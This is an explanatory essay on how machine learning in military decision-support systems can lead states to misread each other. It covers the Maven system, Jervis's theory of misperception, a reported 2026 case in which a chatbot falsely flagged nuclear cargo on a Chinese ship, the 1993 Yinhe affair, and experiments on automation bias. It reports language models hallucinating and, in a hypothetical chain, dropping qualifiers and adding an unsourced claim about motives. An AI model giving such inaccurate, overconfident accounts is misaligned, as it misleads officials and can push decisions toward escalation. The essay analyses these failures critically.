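# How machine learning and big data in military decisions can make states misread each other

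## How militaries use machine learning, and how states misread each other

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in satellite images, merge reports from many sensors, propose targets and estimate what a rival will do next. In the study of international politics, misperception means a state's false belief about another state's capabilities, actions or intentions. Most causes of misperception are older than computers. But with machine learning, governments get more of their beliefs about rivals from software, which can be wrong in ways its users cannot easily see.

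### How a model turns examples into an answer

An air force might want software that spots mobile missile launchers in aerial photographs. No programmer can write down what a launcher looks like from every angle, in snow, under netting or half inside a shed. So people collect thousands of photographs as training data and label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds in a photograph, measures the gap between the formula's answer and the label, and shifts every number a little to shrink that gap. After many passes, the answers come close to the labels. Engineers then test the model on labelled photographs that were not used in training.

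For a new photograph, the model may return a score of 0.83 for "launcher", which the display may turn into a coloured box around a shape. The score reflects how closely the photograph resembles the launchers in the training data, and doesn't confirm that a launcher is there. Someone also has to choose the score above which a box appears. At 0.9 the software misses more real launchers, at 0.6 it marks more fuel trucks as launchers, and no threshold eliminates both errors unless the model separates the two perfectly. The score also doesn't show whether conditions have changed. A model fitted to desert photographs may return the same 0.83 for a timber lorry under snow. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which people use the model.

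Large language models, which power chatbots, apply the same method to text. The training program shows the model the beginning of a passage and adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the word that comes next. After training on very large amounts of text, the model can write a reply by producing one likely word after another. The reply reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Developers train the model further by rewarding correct answers, which makes false statements less common but does not eliminate them. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

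*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that nobody can guarantee that a system built on probabilities will behave exactly as intended or give the correct answer. Engineers can make such systems more robust, but according to the brief, the known techniques tend to solve one problem and may worsen another.

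### What armed forces use it for

Most of this reaches a commander through a decision-support system, software that analyses information and gives decision-makers assessments, targets or options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list six functions of these systems. The system collects data of every kind, from radar reports to social media feeds, in one knowledge base. It generates findings suited to each user and lets users build their own displays. It automates the steps that follow a decision, including drafting orders and situation reports. It also shares the knowledge base with other authorised users and connects to older military systems so users don't have to retype coordinates.

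In their examples, the word "findings" covers a wide range. An air defender gets a list of airborne objects that might pose a threat and the units that could intercept them. A combatant commander, one of the senior officers who direct US forces across a region or a function, gets a notice that an adversary is behaving unusually, along with a risk assessment and suggestions for deterring the adversary. The commander's notice is much harder to produce from data because it concerns what another government may be up to, rather than objects in the sky.

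A separate CSET report on decision-support systems distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Wars are also rare, so there are few examples to fit a model to. According to the report, no system can fully remove the uncertainty from questions such as "What will the enemy do?" Interest in forecasting has grown nonetheless. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, attributes part of this growth to reports that commercial AI systems had predicted events leading up to the invasion of Ukraine.

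The main American example of a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which relies partly on Palantir's own demonstrations, the system now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models trained on millions of labelled pictures outline possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and another tool suggests which weapon to assign to which target. A Reuters report published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026)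 adds that Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Maven spread quickly. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The system had about 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes figures a Pentagon official gave at a conference: about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September. The official linked the increase to the war with Iran. The Pentagon also raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 its deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget.

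Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for analysing data. This should reduce the number of lost spreadsheets and mistyped coordinates. But an error in the shared picture can now reach many headquarters at once, and they have fewer separate systems to check it against.

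Other countries besides the United States use or are testing such systems. Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with decision support at both the tactical and the strategic level. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. This is roughly why few rules apply to such software. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons covers machines that select and engage targets, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this gap rests on a flawed presumption that such software leaves the human role intact.

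### Why states misread each other

The classic account of misperception comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) drew a numbered set of hypotheses from psychology and diplomatic history, and he later wrote a book on the subject, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

He starts from the claim that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, especially when the data are ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and some at first mistook them for normal cards. European statesmen made a similar mistake after the Franco-Prussian War. The German chancellor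 Bismarck mainly wanted to keep what Germany had won, but for at least ten years most of them believed he was planning aggression, because his manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like the manoeuvres they remembered him using to prepare for war.

Jervis did not think this was stupid, because nobody can interpret a fact without some theory. A government that revised its view of a rival with every new report could not hold a consistent view. He observes that Churchill, who happened to be right, fitted each Nazi action to his own hypotheses just as Chamberlain did. But when a report seems to confirm what leaders believe, they often overestimate how much independent support it gives, because the belief has already shaped how they read it. Model outputs can be misread in the same way. A score of 0.83 looks precise but is ambiguous evidence, and officials who expect hostility will find it easy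 to read as confirmation.

Several of Jervis's other hypotheses concern accidents. States tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. When a rival's action hurts or threatens them, they are apt to believe that it was meant to. Jervis gives the example of a quarrel between Washington and Berlin over Samoa in the late 1880s, when agents of both governments on the islands behaved provocatively. Each capital assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each grew more suspicious of a government that was in fact trying to settle the dispute. Faulty software could cause much the same misunderstanding. The government whose system failed knows that it meant no harm and, by another of Jervis's hypotheses, will tend to assume that the other side knows this too.

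He also thought that statesmen seem to wrongly see a threat more often than they are lulled by an aggressor, partly because officials feel they are playing safe when they assume the worst. He added that assuming the worst may be reasonable if trusting an enemy is dangerous enough.

### How an error makes a conflict worse

After a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers, the US Air Force asked the research institute RAND to study escalation. The resulting study, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A state can therefore escalate without believing it has, because another participant's view is enough.

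Accidental escalation happens when an action nobody intended makes a conflict worse. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan. India called it an accident, and no one was hurt, but *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, notes the fear that Pakistan might answer in kind. If it had, and a fight had followed, the escalation would have been accidental. Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate action makes a conflict worse, and the state that took it did not expect its rival to see it as escalation. For example, a government might send bombers on patrol to calm its allies, and its rival might take the patrol for the start of an attack. RAND's study recommends that states manage their own forces to guard against accidental escalation, and clarify thresholds to guard against inadvertent escalation.

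The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This suggests that war by pure malfunction is unlikely. It does less to ease the worry about misperception, since a leader who orders an attack because of a false report has still authorised it.

The CSET brief on decision advantage connects failures of AI to escalation by three pathways:

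- Offensive operations that use AI, or that interfere with a rival's AI, can cause failures nobody foresaw. The effects may cascade into accidental escalation.
- AI systems that are insecure, badly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem can feed bad information into decisions. Leaders who act on it may escalate inadvertently.
- A government that finds one of its AI systems compromised may begin to doubt whether its most important forces work or would survive an attack. If war seems close, that doubt may push it to escalate deliberately.

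The doubt in the third pathway may matter more as the technology improves. CNAS (2026) expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what military AI can do, partly because adversaries could compromise it. CSET sees a dilemma behind all three pathways, in which leaders use AI to reduce their uncertainty about a rival but then become uncertain about whether the AI has failed.

Some analysts also think AI could lower the danger. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, lists giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalating crises among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk. SCSP also sees value in a warning system that gives leaders more time to respond to a crisis.

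### One reading, from satellite to head of government

A hypothetical case shows where errors can enter. Two hostile neighbours, A and B, are going through a tense month. One night, A's radar satellite passes over a depot in B and records twelve long vehicles beside an open gate. The vehicles are heavy transporters waiting for repair.

The data can be misleading even before a model analyzes them. The satellite passes only a few times a day, so A has a snapshot of the vehicles but no record of how they got there. A has also spent years photographing B's missile bases but has rarely photographed its repair yards, so its training data contain many images of launchers and few of broken transporters. B could deliberately make the data more misleading with decoys, camouflage or data poisoning (corrupting training data on purpose so that the resulting model errs), but in this case it has done none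 of these.

Next, the recognition model gives each of the twelve shapes a score of about 0.83 for "launcher." The twelve detections are weaker evidence than they look, because the vehicles are of one type, under one light, in one image. If the model is wrong about one, it is probably wrong about all of them. A second program merges the image with an intercepted phone call about "moving out on Friday" and a social media video of a convoy. If the video shows the same transporters on their way to the depot, the program may count one event as two. CNA lists this kind of problem among the technical challenges, noting that AI systems inside a larger system can interact in complex and unpredictable ways.

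A forecasting model then uses the merged picture to raise its estimate of the probability of an attack within the week from 5 to 40 per cent. The model was trained on few wars and has no observations of what B's leaders intend. A language model then drafts a half-page summary for the defence ministry. It changes "objects resembling launchers" to "launchers", omits the scores, and adds a sentence about B's motives that is not in any source.

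The analyst on the night shift has ten minutes. She may accept the draft because it comes from the system, a tendency known as automation bias that researchers have measured in experiments. She may also reject it because last week's alarm was false, which would be just as bad if the launchers were real. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that people who misunderstand a system's limits rely on it too much or too little, and that either mistake can feed escalation. CNA's list of human problems adds unskilled use, the fading of skills that people no longer practise, and less time for leaders to decide. Another satellite pass in six hours might settle the question, but leaders may not be willing to wait for it.

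The chain can be unreliable even if each of these steps is usually right. If each of five steps were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right only about 77% of the time.

A general tells A's head of government only that B has moved twelve launchers out of storage. He has thought for years that B wants a war, and the report fits that belief. He puts the air defences on alert and sends a brigade to the border, steps he regards as purely defensive. B's leaders know that their transporters are waiting for spare parts. They don't know that a photograph of a repair yard led A to send the brigade, so they look for the reason inside A. The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* describes how a state takes a rival's threat for unprovoked malice and misses that the rival is responding to something it did. B's generals ask for new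 satellite images of the border, and B's software starts marking A's vehicles.

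## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Something close to this hypothetical case seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. A chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim circulated in the US military in an intelligence report, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

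The account rests on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, all four told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and only two said that aircraft were already in the air. The remark that the report "almost started a war", which many headlines repeated, comes from one person.

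### How a guess became an intelligence report

The analyst who wrote the report entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, into a chatbot. According to Ynetnews, this intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo.

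Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach this conclusion. But a chatbot could plausibly misinterpret a manifest, because the entries are short and commercial. An entry like "vacuum pumps, 40 units" would fit either a food-packing plant or a uranium enrichment plant. If someone asks a language model what such goods are for, it produces a likely-sounding answer but can't inspect the cargo. If the question also mentions a Chinese ship and Iran, that answer may well be about weapons, because so much writing about China, Iran and industrial equipment is about weapons.

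The analyst may have been ready to believe such an answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the war had started over Washington's vow to keep nuclear weapons from Tehran. An American analyst would therefore have been looking for something like a smuggled nuclear cargo. Jervis's point about ambiguous evidence applies here.

Mixing sources probably made the answer look better supported than it was. Suppose an intercepted call mentions a delivery to an engineering firm, and a public trade record shows that a firm with a similar name once bought restricted equipment. Neither is evidence of nuclear parts on this particular ship, but a chatbot can combine them into a claim that the ship is carrying nuclear parts, and two kinds of source will seem to support it. A careful analyst keeps the intercept, the trade record and her own inference separate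 because each can be wrong for different reasons. Once a model has merged them, a reader can't tell which parts of the claim come from the intercept, which come from the trade record, and which have no source.

Outlets disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the two kinds of material. Most retellings say the chatbot did, but the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed both kinds to the chatbot. An analyst who supplied the material could have compared the answer with it. If the chatbot searched government databases by itself, the analyst may never have seen the items it used.

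The analyst then used AI a second time to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This added no information about the ship but may have done the most damage. According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Anyone looking at the analyst's screen would know that a language model had produced the answer. They could also see how the analyst had phrased the question, and could ask it again in other words to see if the answer changed. A formatted report omits the model's role and the question unless the writer deliberately includes them. Rewriting can also make the wording more certain. If the first answer was that the goods were "consistent with" nuclear use, a model asked to produce a crisp report may drop the qualifier,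 as the language model did with "objects resembling launchers" in the hypothetical case. This can easily turn a guess into a finding, though nobody has reported that it happened with the Chinese ship.

Before language models, the officials' habit of trusting reports in the proper format was probably a good one. Such a report took a trained person some hours to write, and that person had usually read the sources, so the format was some evidence of care, though never proof. Software can now produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has read the sources.

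Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. This seems right about the analyst, if the analyst had evidence that should have raised doubt. It fits the commanders less well, because they had trusted a colleague's report and learned only late that a chatbot was involved. Training commanders to be wary of chatbots would have done little good here, since they didn't know they were reading a chatbot's work. A line near the top of the report stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted someone to check sooner.

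Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. It is unknown what made them look, and the check may have been routine or lucky. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, there is also no information about which checks the report had passed before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew of the error. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but according to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

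### Gaps in the story

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so nobody outside the government can tell how bad the mistake was. Many human analysts could mistake industrial parts for nearly identical centrifuge parts, but reporting nuclear components in a cargo of unrelated goods, such as garden furniture, would be a much stranger failure. The source who called the report "entirely false" could have been describing either kind of mistake.

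The public accounts also omit the ship's name and the exact date. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says the supposed components were going to Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds, without giving a source, that the vessel continued on its commercial voyage. TechRadar's headline turned the components into "nuclear arms on board", so a claim can evidently become stronger as it passes through a newsroom, as it can in a chain of command.

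These retellings also add less support than their number suggests, because the dozens of articles that describe the aircraft in the air all seem to trace back to the same four people.

Outlets differ on the analyst's employer too. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynetnews and others place the analyst in its parent organisation, Special Operations Command, using information from the Pacific command. If the second version is right, the analyst may have been far from the people who collected the intelligence, who could have explained the manifest entries.

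The tool might have been a commercial chatbot or a government one. If it was an ordinary commercial product, the analyst may have typed secret material into a company's system, which would be serious in itself. The distinction may make little difference to the risk of hallucination, though. Hindustan Times quotes a former senior official as telling CNN that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick."

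The analyst may have used GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon offers to its staff, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says this isn't clear. The article quotes the promise that users could "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse images with the platform. The analyst used AI for research and formatting, but many other chatbots do both, so the match is weak evidence. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil within five months.

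By January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. That number suggests how many people could now produce a report in the same way. One of CNN's sources claimed that the hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence community, but without a count this is hard to interpret. Several veteran officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) had already reported that intelligence agencies thought the technology should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend".

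The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had no immediate answer for reporters, according to The Straits Times. Militaries often decline to discuss operations, so their silence doesn't confirm the story. The basic sequence is probably right, though, because four sources gave compatible accounts to a large news organisation.

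Two days after CNN's report, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, which carried a fairly restrained response from analysts. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for mechanisms to keep technological failures from growing into security crises, and said these need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the old practice of checking information against several sources. The newspaper's choice of analysts may reflect the tone Beijing preferred, but their comments are individual views, not a government reply.

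### The Yinhe, 1993

The United States had wrongly suspected a Chinese ship before, in a case where no AI was involved. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), American intelligence learned in the summer of 1993 that Iran had placed a large order with China for chemical weapons ingredients, and began tracking and photographing a container ship called the Yinhe, or "Milky Way".

van Heijst (2018), in *Spy vs Spy*, presents the recollections of John Tkacik, then the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Tkacik and his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold". It went to the White House in the president's daily intelligence brief, and word spread that the national security adviser, Tony Lake, was planning to stop the ship on the high seas. American officials worried that China would get rid of the evidence if they raised the matter too early. So they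 first asked the foreign ministry a general question, whether selling the chemical to foreign countries was against Chinese law, and waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before they made the accusation.

Customs officers in Singapore then boarded the ship and found the suspect container listed on its manifest. They could not open the container because the crew had stacked the cargo too tightly for the doors to move, so they shone flashlights into the hold and left. Tkacik recalls that when China denied everything, the Americans had the manifest showing that the container was there. But the manifest was no evidence of what was inside the container, which was the only point at issue.

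The claim became stronger as it rose through the government. The intelligence concerned ingredients for chemical weapons, but The Independent's *US cargo threat* quotes Secretary of State Warren Christopher as saying, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship." Christopher, not a language model, left out "ingredients for" when he spoke publicly.

American warships followed the Yinhe for more than a month. Richards (1993) reported in *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* that the warships kept it from passing the Strait of Hormuz and that the United Arab Emirates, under pressure from Washington, refused to let it dock. President Jiang Zemin denied that the ship carried the chemicals, and The Independent reported that China offered to let the cargo be checked at Dubai. The governments eventually agreed on an inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, with the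 Saudis as a neutral third party and American experts advising.

The Americans went straight to the container they suspected. Tkacik remembers that it held "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff." They then searched the other containers and found nothing there either. The Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993) names the two chemicals at issue, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which are used to make mustard gas and nerve gas.

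The reason the intelligence was wrong is still disputed. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, offered an explanation in February 1994, which Stanford University News Service reported in *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. According to his sources in China, the chemicals had been on the ship's original loading list, but Chinese customs had stopped them, and an American agent who had reported the list to Washington had not updated the report. If so, the intelligence was accurate when the agent sent it but went out of date. Hua's sources are unnamed and his account is convenient for Beijing, so it is no more than plausible.

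Both sides saw intent in the mistake. Washington had delayed its accusation to protect the evidence, but Hua concluded from the delay that Washington "wanted to disgrace China". On the American side, Tkacik's colleagues had suspected even before the inspection that China was setting them up, and he says they never worked out whether it was a trap or bad luck. Hua insisted that it was not a sting and that the Chinese had assumed the agent would correct his report. If he was right, each government mistook a clerical failure for a plan by the other, which is the pattern Jervis described in the quarrel over Samoa.

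After the mistake, Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe whenever Americans came to them with intelligence about weapons sales, according to Tkacik. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* later suggested that the episode might have made the United States reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence, at a time when Chinese middlemen really were selling poison gas ingredients to Iran.

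### What the chatbot changed

The Yinhe case shows that an error like the one in 2026 can happen without a chatbot. In 1993, experienced officials with good access were wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo for more than a month. They also went further than their successors did in 2026, because they made the accusation in public and forced an inspection. This suggests that putting more people between the intelligence and the decision would not solve the problem.

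But the 1993 error probably came from faulty information given to analysts, and only opening the container could settle the matter. If CNN's sources are right, the 2026 error arose when software interpreted the information, so officials could discover it by checking the underlying material. Such a mistake should be easier to catch if someone knows to look. The report's standard format made that less likely, because readers had no reason to think it needed more checking than any other report.

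Fewer people also seem to have needed convincing in 2026 than in 1993. In 1993 State Department analysts, the CIA and the White House argued over the evidence and considered whether it was a trap. According to accounts of the 2026 incident, one analyst with a chatbot produced a document that set aircraft moving. Ynetnews quoted one of CNN's sources as saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Some of the speed surely came from the war, though. The United States was not fighting Iran in 1993, and a commander in a war zone who hears of nuclear components on a passing ship has reason to hurry, regardless of who wrote the report.

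Time mattered in 1993 because it left room for diplomacy. China could deny the charge, propose an inspection and bargain over who would carry it out, and the dispute ended in embarrassment instead of shooting. An armed boarding would have skipped those steps. It is impossible to know whether it would have led to fighting. The crew might have submitted, and Beijing might have settled for a furious protest and compensation. The MIT Center for International Studies' argument about accidental wars suggests that war would still have required a decision by leaders. But they would have been deciding after American troops had seized a Chinese ship over a nuclear cargo that didn't exist, and many people in Beijing would have considered a chatbot's mistake a poor excuse.

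Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the episode all too believable. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. She said a bad officer doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data is or even ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the evidence behind it.

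This seems the most reasonable reading of the two ships. Tkacik's colleagues were overconfident, but they knew what their confidence rested on and could at least argue about whether the source was lying. The officials of 2026 could not have had that argument about the chatbot until they learned that one was involved. Schneider's claim is still a judgement from experience, not a measurement. To test it, someone would have to compare how often the military withdrew intelligence reports before and after its analysts had chatbots, and allow for the much larger number of reports that analysts can now write.

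## Experiments on how far people trust an algorithm's advice

Researchers can measure part of what worries Schneider by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they take it. Few have done this with soldiers. The closest experiment, in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with civilians of about the same age.

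### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course on international relations emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Each cadet had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. Five of the real rounds were easier, with enough visible in the picture to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, one of the features could be completely hidden.

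After answering, the cadet usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In some rounds the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood.

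The civilians had taken an identical survey in 2022. They were 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians did, in 14% of the rounds with advice compared with 23%. (These rates come from the paper's summary tables. Its text gives lower ones, 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio between the groups is similar.) Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so the researchers also looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. But these rates count all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of them. In the rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting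 for differences such as age and sex.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading, because they counted every failure to switch after correct advice, and their totals are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include many people who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

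The researchers think West Point's training may explain why cadets made fewer errors, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model, only being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, not knowledge of AI or scores in the practice rounds. The difference could reflect military training, the kind of person who enters West Point, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. It could also reflect effort, since the civilians got 52% right in practice, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%.

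### The survey in nine countries

The civilians came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to trust it about the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

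Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to about 25% for those in between and fell to about 16% for those with the highest.

The effect is modest, and the top end of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 got both knowledge questions fully right. Switching measures reliance on advice, which may be good or bad. Among people who did poorly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with more background in AI, which is better evidence that knowledge helps.

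People were more likely to change their minds on an algorithm's advice than on a human's when the adviser was still in training. The reverse was true when the adviser had been extensively tested.

These switching rates understate how persuasive the advice was. Advice that is right at random agrees with a person's first answer half the time, and hardly anyone switches when the adviser agrees with them. The average switching rate across the whole survey was 23%, which implies that people switched in roughly 45% of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them.

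### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is trusting a machine when other evidence should raise doubt. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's. Both can lead to deaths. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries made 11 launches, two of which shot down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the three deaths partly to errors in the automated identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

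Suppose an air-defence operator and a machine each classify the same 100 aircraft. The machine gets 90 right, the operator gets 80 right, and both are wrong about 4. They therefore disagree about 22, and the machine is right about 16 of these and the operator about 6.

| What the operator does | Errors in 100 aircraft |
|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 10 |
| Never follows the machine | 20 |
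| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 15 on average |
| Checks each disagreement and settles 18 of the 22 correctly | 8 |

A person who never follows the machine makes twice as many errors as one who always does. Checking the disagreements reduces errors further only if she settles at least 17 of the 22 correctly. If she overrules the machine on a hunch, she may well do worse than if she had always followed it. Even settling all 22 correctly would leave 4 errors, because she has no reason to look again at an aircraft when she and the machine agree.

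### Is a human's approval enough?

Officials often answer worries about military AI by saying that a person approves each decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

There is a good case for having people check a machine's advice. Commanders are legally responsible for lethal targeting decisions, which gives them a reason to be careful, and they may know things that are not in the machine's data. People also make different mistakes from machines, so they can catch some of their errors, as with the 6 aircraft in the example. Human officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

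But the person who approves a machine's recommendation needs some way to find out that it is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people have no way to do so. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 people, participants simulated directing drone strikes. They saw eight images in succession, each for about two thirds of a second, with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

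The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answers 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random. They still showed some judgement, as they were more likely to keep a correct answer and less likely to reverse an initial answer of "civilian".

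Participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so looking longer gave them no new information. An officer with an hour to consider a target is in much the same position if she has only the machine's own summary. Deferring is understandable when you are unsure and think the adviser is competent, but your approval then adds very little to the adviser's judgment.

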